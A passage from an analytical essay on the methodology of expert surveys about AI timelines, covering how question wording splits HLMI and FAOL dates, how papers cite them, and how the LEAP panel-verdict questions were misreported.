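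Adamczewski replies that the organisers already combine answers to differently worded questions. They published HLMI and FAOL separately but merged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms, and a consistent opponent of merging would have to separate those too. He would keep the separate results available, but he thinks a useful result requires some aggregation. This is a fair criticism of the organisers, but it doesn't quite answer the objection. The two answer forms are about the same event by construction, while part of the dispute is whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event.

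### Whether the experts have an opinion to measure

In a footnote, Adamczewski concedes that part of the spread in the answers comes from the wording, so purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. He regards this as a rather philosophical point, but it has practical consequences. If respondents had no date in mind before they read the question, there is no *B* in the algebra above for the wording errors to deviate from.

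Most respondents had probably not worked out a date in advance. Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6% of their respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. The others may have had only a vague idea, such as "not soon, but probably this century", which fits 2047 about as well as 2095. Respondents with such a vague idea have to come up with a 50% year on the spot, and the question's wording can easily influence their answer.

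In the extinction experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' median chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of unlikely events. These answers are hard to combine, because their ordinary average is 1% but the geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 38,000. It is hard to believe that either average is what the graduates really thought.

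AI researchers may be less easily influenced than college graduates. Grace and colleagues suggest that technical expertise and quantitative training might protect their respondents. They also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. If experience with small probabilities worked like the examples in Karger's experiment, Grace and colleagues would have expected lower probabilities. The median answers to their four questions about outcomes as bad as extinction were 5% or 10%, but all four asked for percentages, so they don't show what researchers would say if asked for odds.

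Question wording alone does not easily explain some patterns in the answers. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America, although both groups read the same questions. Something the respondents already believed or felt must have affected their answers, even if it was only general optimism about technology.

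People who spend longer on such questions also seem to form stable views. In 2022, Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament with 88 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 74 specialists in AI and other existential risks. The organisers' summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money for persuading others. Participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear weapons. The tournament shows that people can hold settled opinions about the distant future, but not that the survey respondents did, because the tournament gave its participants time to argue and a survey takes only a few minutes.

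Grace and colleagues, who organised the AI surveys, take a middle position. They write that large framing effects suggest even the combined answer to a question is "not an accurate guide". They also note that subject experts often forecast poorly, and that the survey respondents disagreed so much that only some can be close to the truth. But they think AI researchers know the technology and its history well enough to be among the people best placed to make educated guesses. They recommend combining these guesses with other evidence, including trends in AI progress, economic models and forecasts by people with good track records.

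They also mention that the average of many poor predictions can be fairly accurate. This works when people make different mistakes, which partly cancel. An error caused by the wording affects everyone who reads the question, so adding respondents doesn't remove it. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 one, yet the two answer forms still gave dates for HLMI that were 17 years apart.

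### Choosing one question

Someone can accept that wording matters and still think that one of the questions measures opinion better. The best argument for the HLMI question is that its dates resemble other people's forecasts. Grace and colleagues compare their results with forecasts from a 2023 review by Wynroe and others, which covered both personal judgements and calculations from models.

| Forecast | Year of a 50% chance |
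|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting website, in 2023 | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra, AI safety researcher, in 2022 | 2040 |
| Samotsvety, a group of forecasters | 2043 |
| Holden Karnofsky, AI safety writer, in 2021 | 2060 |
| HLMI, 2022 and 2023 surveys | 2060 and 2047 |
| FAOL, 2022 and 2023 surveys | 2164 and 2116 |
| Model based on the computing power of brains | 2052 |
| Model of when whole-brain emulation will be possible | 2064 |
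| Two other models | After 2100 |
| Model based on the number of insights needed | After 3000 |

Both HLMI dates are within the range of the personal judgements, but the FAOL date from the 2023 survey is 56 years later than the latest of them. The respondents' forecasts for their own subfields are also much closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date.

However, agreement between forecasts is weak evidence that they are right. The people in the table follow the same news and may well have read the same surveys, so their judgements are not independent. Some were forecasting general AI and others AI that transforms the economy, which could happen at different times. The dates from the models vary much more, and three of the five are after 2100, which fits FAOL better than HLMI. The comparison also becomes outdated quickly. The Metaculus date moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025, while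 the published dates from the 2023 survey stayed the same.

Before answering the FAOL question, respondents had considered surgeons, AI researchers and the hardest job to automate, so they had more reasons in mind than someone who had read only a definition. If thinking about obstacles corrects an overoptimistic first impression, the later date is the better one. But thinking about obstacles can also lead people to exaggerate them, and the respondents' own answers about what would follow HLMI imply a much earlier date for automating every profession.

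#### Which date people quote

Most people who cite the survey's date for human-level AI use HLMI, usually without giving either argument. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 papers listed by Google Scholar as citing the 2024 report. Eleven gave no numbers from the survey, one gave dates for two narrow tasks and one gave only the extinction estimates. Of the seven that gave a date for human-level AI, six gave HLMI alone and one gave both HLMI and FAOL.

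Seven papers are a small sample, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance. If the choice of date had been random in the six papers that give only one, the probability of all six using HLMI would be about 1 in 64. Some authors may have had good reasons for choosing it, since several of the papers are about existential risk, for which the arrival of machines that can do anything may matter more than the automation of the last job. Still, readers learn that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people around 2047, but not that another random group in the same survey gave a date 69 years later.

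The organisers' own summaries are mostly not to blame when authors cite only the HLMI date. The abstract of the article on the 2016 survey gives 45 years for all tasks (HLMI) and 120 years for all jobs. The abstract of the October 2025 article on the 2023 survey gives 10% and 50% dates for each, and its discussion says that respondents expected general human-level performance 13 to 48 years sooner than respondents had a year earlier, "depending on the question". Grace's 2022 blog post is an exception. She led with HLMI alone, but told readers what she had left out. Authors who cited only HLMI had usually seen the date for all jobs too.

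### Reporting a different question from the one asked

A survey that asks only one question about a future event can still mislead if the summary describes a slightly different question. This happened in 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran Karger's tournament.

The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panellists had in fact read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for reality. The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that the institute's report had treated as one:

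- What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
- What is the chance that most of the panel will say it was rapid?
- What percentage of the panel will say it was rapid?

They have different correct answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel will choose "rapid" with a 90% chance if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her answer to the second question should be

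0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

titotal shows that such a person's best answer to the third question is about 35% or 20%, depending on how the organisers score it. The same belief can therefore produce answers of 20%, 23%, 35% or 36%.

The same calculation also works backwards. If 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% would choose it otherwise, an expected share of 23% implies a belief of only about 4% that progress will be rapid. If the panel makes mistakes 10% of the time either way, it implies about 16%. But if panellists misread the question and typed their own probability, the belief is 23%. One superforecaster on the panel said in a forum comment that they had misread it, and titotal thinks that others probably did too, because the scenarios took up three and a half pages and there was no reminder of the question at the end.

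The institute changed its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about the panel's vote because forecasts of the vote can be scored objectively, while people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid. Karger added that even a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can usefully predict what his colleagues will say. The institute considered the error small because several pieces of evidence support each of the report's main findings.

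titotal accepts most of this but replies that one number can't separate a panellist's view of AI from her view of the panel. Someone who expects rapid progress with a 50% chance and trusts the panel could give the same answer as someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. The suggested solution is to ask for the plain probability and add questions that can be scored.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a panel verdict again in spring 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Panellists also estimated when this would happen if it did, and the median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. According to the heading above these results, most experts think AGI will arrive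 this century, with a median date of 2050.

The text under the heading explains the question correctly, but the heading omits both the panel's verdict and the condition. Including the condition changes the year noticeably. If the chance of agreement before 2100 is 80%, the chance of agreement is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065. It does not reach 50% until about 2057 or 2058. This calculation treats the medians as if they came from one person. Unlike the fixed-probabilities form of the HLMI question, this question let people say that the event might not happen, but the headline year leaves out that doubt.

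### Reading the changes instead of the dates

Someone who distrusts every date might still trust the difference between two surveys. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high still shows whether a person has lost weight. In the same way, if a question's wording always multiplies the expected wait by some unknown factor *m*, that factor cancels when one divides the later answer by the earlier one:

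(*m* × *W₂₀₂₃*) / (*m* × *W₂₀₂₂*) = *W₂₀₂₃* / *W₂₀₂₂*.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the waits for HLMI and FAOL both shrank by a little over a third, which fits this view well. Grace and colleagues also found that the differences between question versions and between regions persisted across all their surveys, as they should if the wording has a steady effect. On this view, the finding that researchers' expected wait fell by about a third in a year is sound, even if the estimates of 2047 and 2116 are not.

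Reporting the change in years loses this advantage. The HLMI date moved 13 years and the FAOL date 48, so a journalist could make the shift look modest or dramatic by choosing which to report. The proportions don't always agree either. Between 2016 and 2022, the wait for HLMI shortened by about 16% while the wait for FAOL grew by about 18%. Small samples may explain the disagreement, but they also make any trend between two surveys unreliable.

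People can also read the same wording differently. The organisers ran the 2023 survey in the first year after ChatGPT's release, and a respondent who had spent that year using a chatbot may have pictured something different by "high-level machine intelligence" than a respondent did in 2016. If so, *m* changed, and part of the apparent change in opinion is a change in how people understood the question. Even from a reliable trend, a government or a pension fund can't learn when to expect the event, which is what most people wanted the year for.

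Asking the same people again at least removes the difference between samples. The institute did this with a question about how important AI will be by 2040, rated on a ten-level scale that Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. 264 experts and superforecasters answered in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

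The choice of statistic also affects how large the change seems. The experts' average moved by only a fifth of a level, but the share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.
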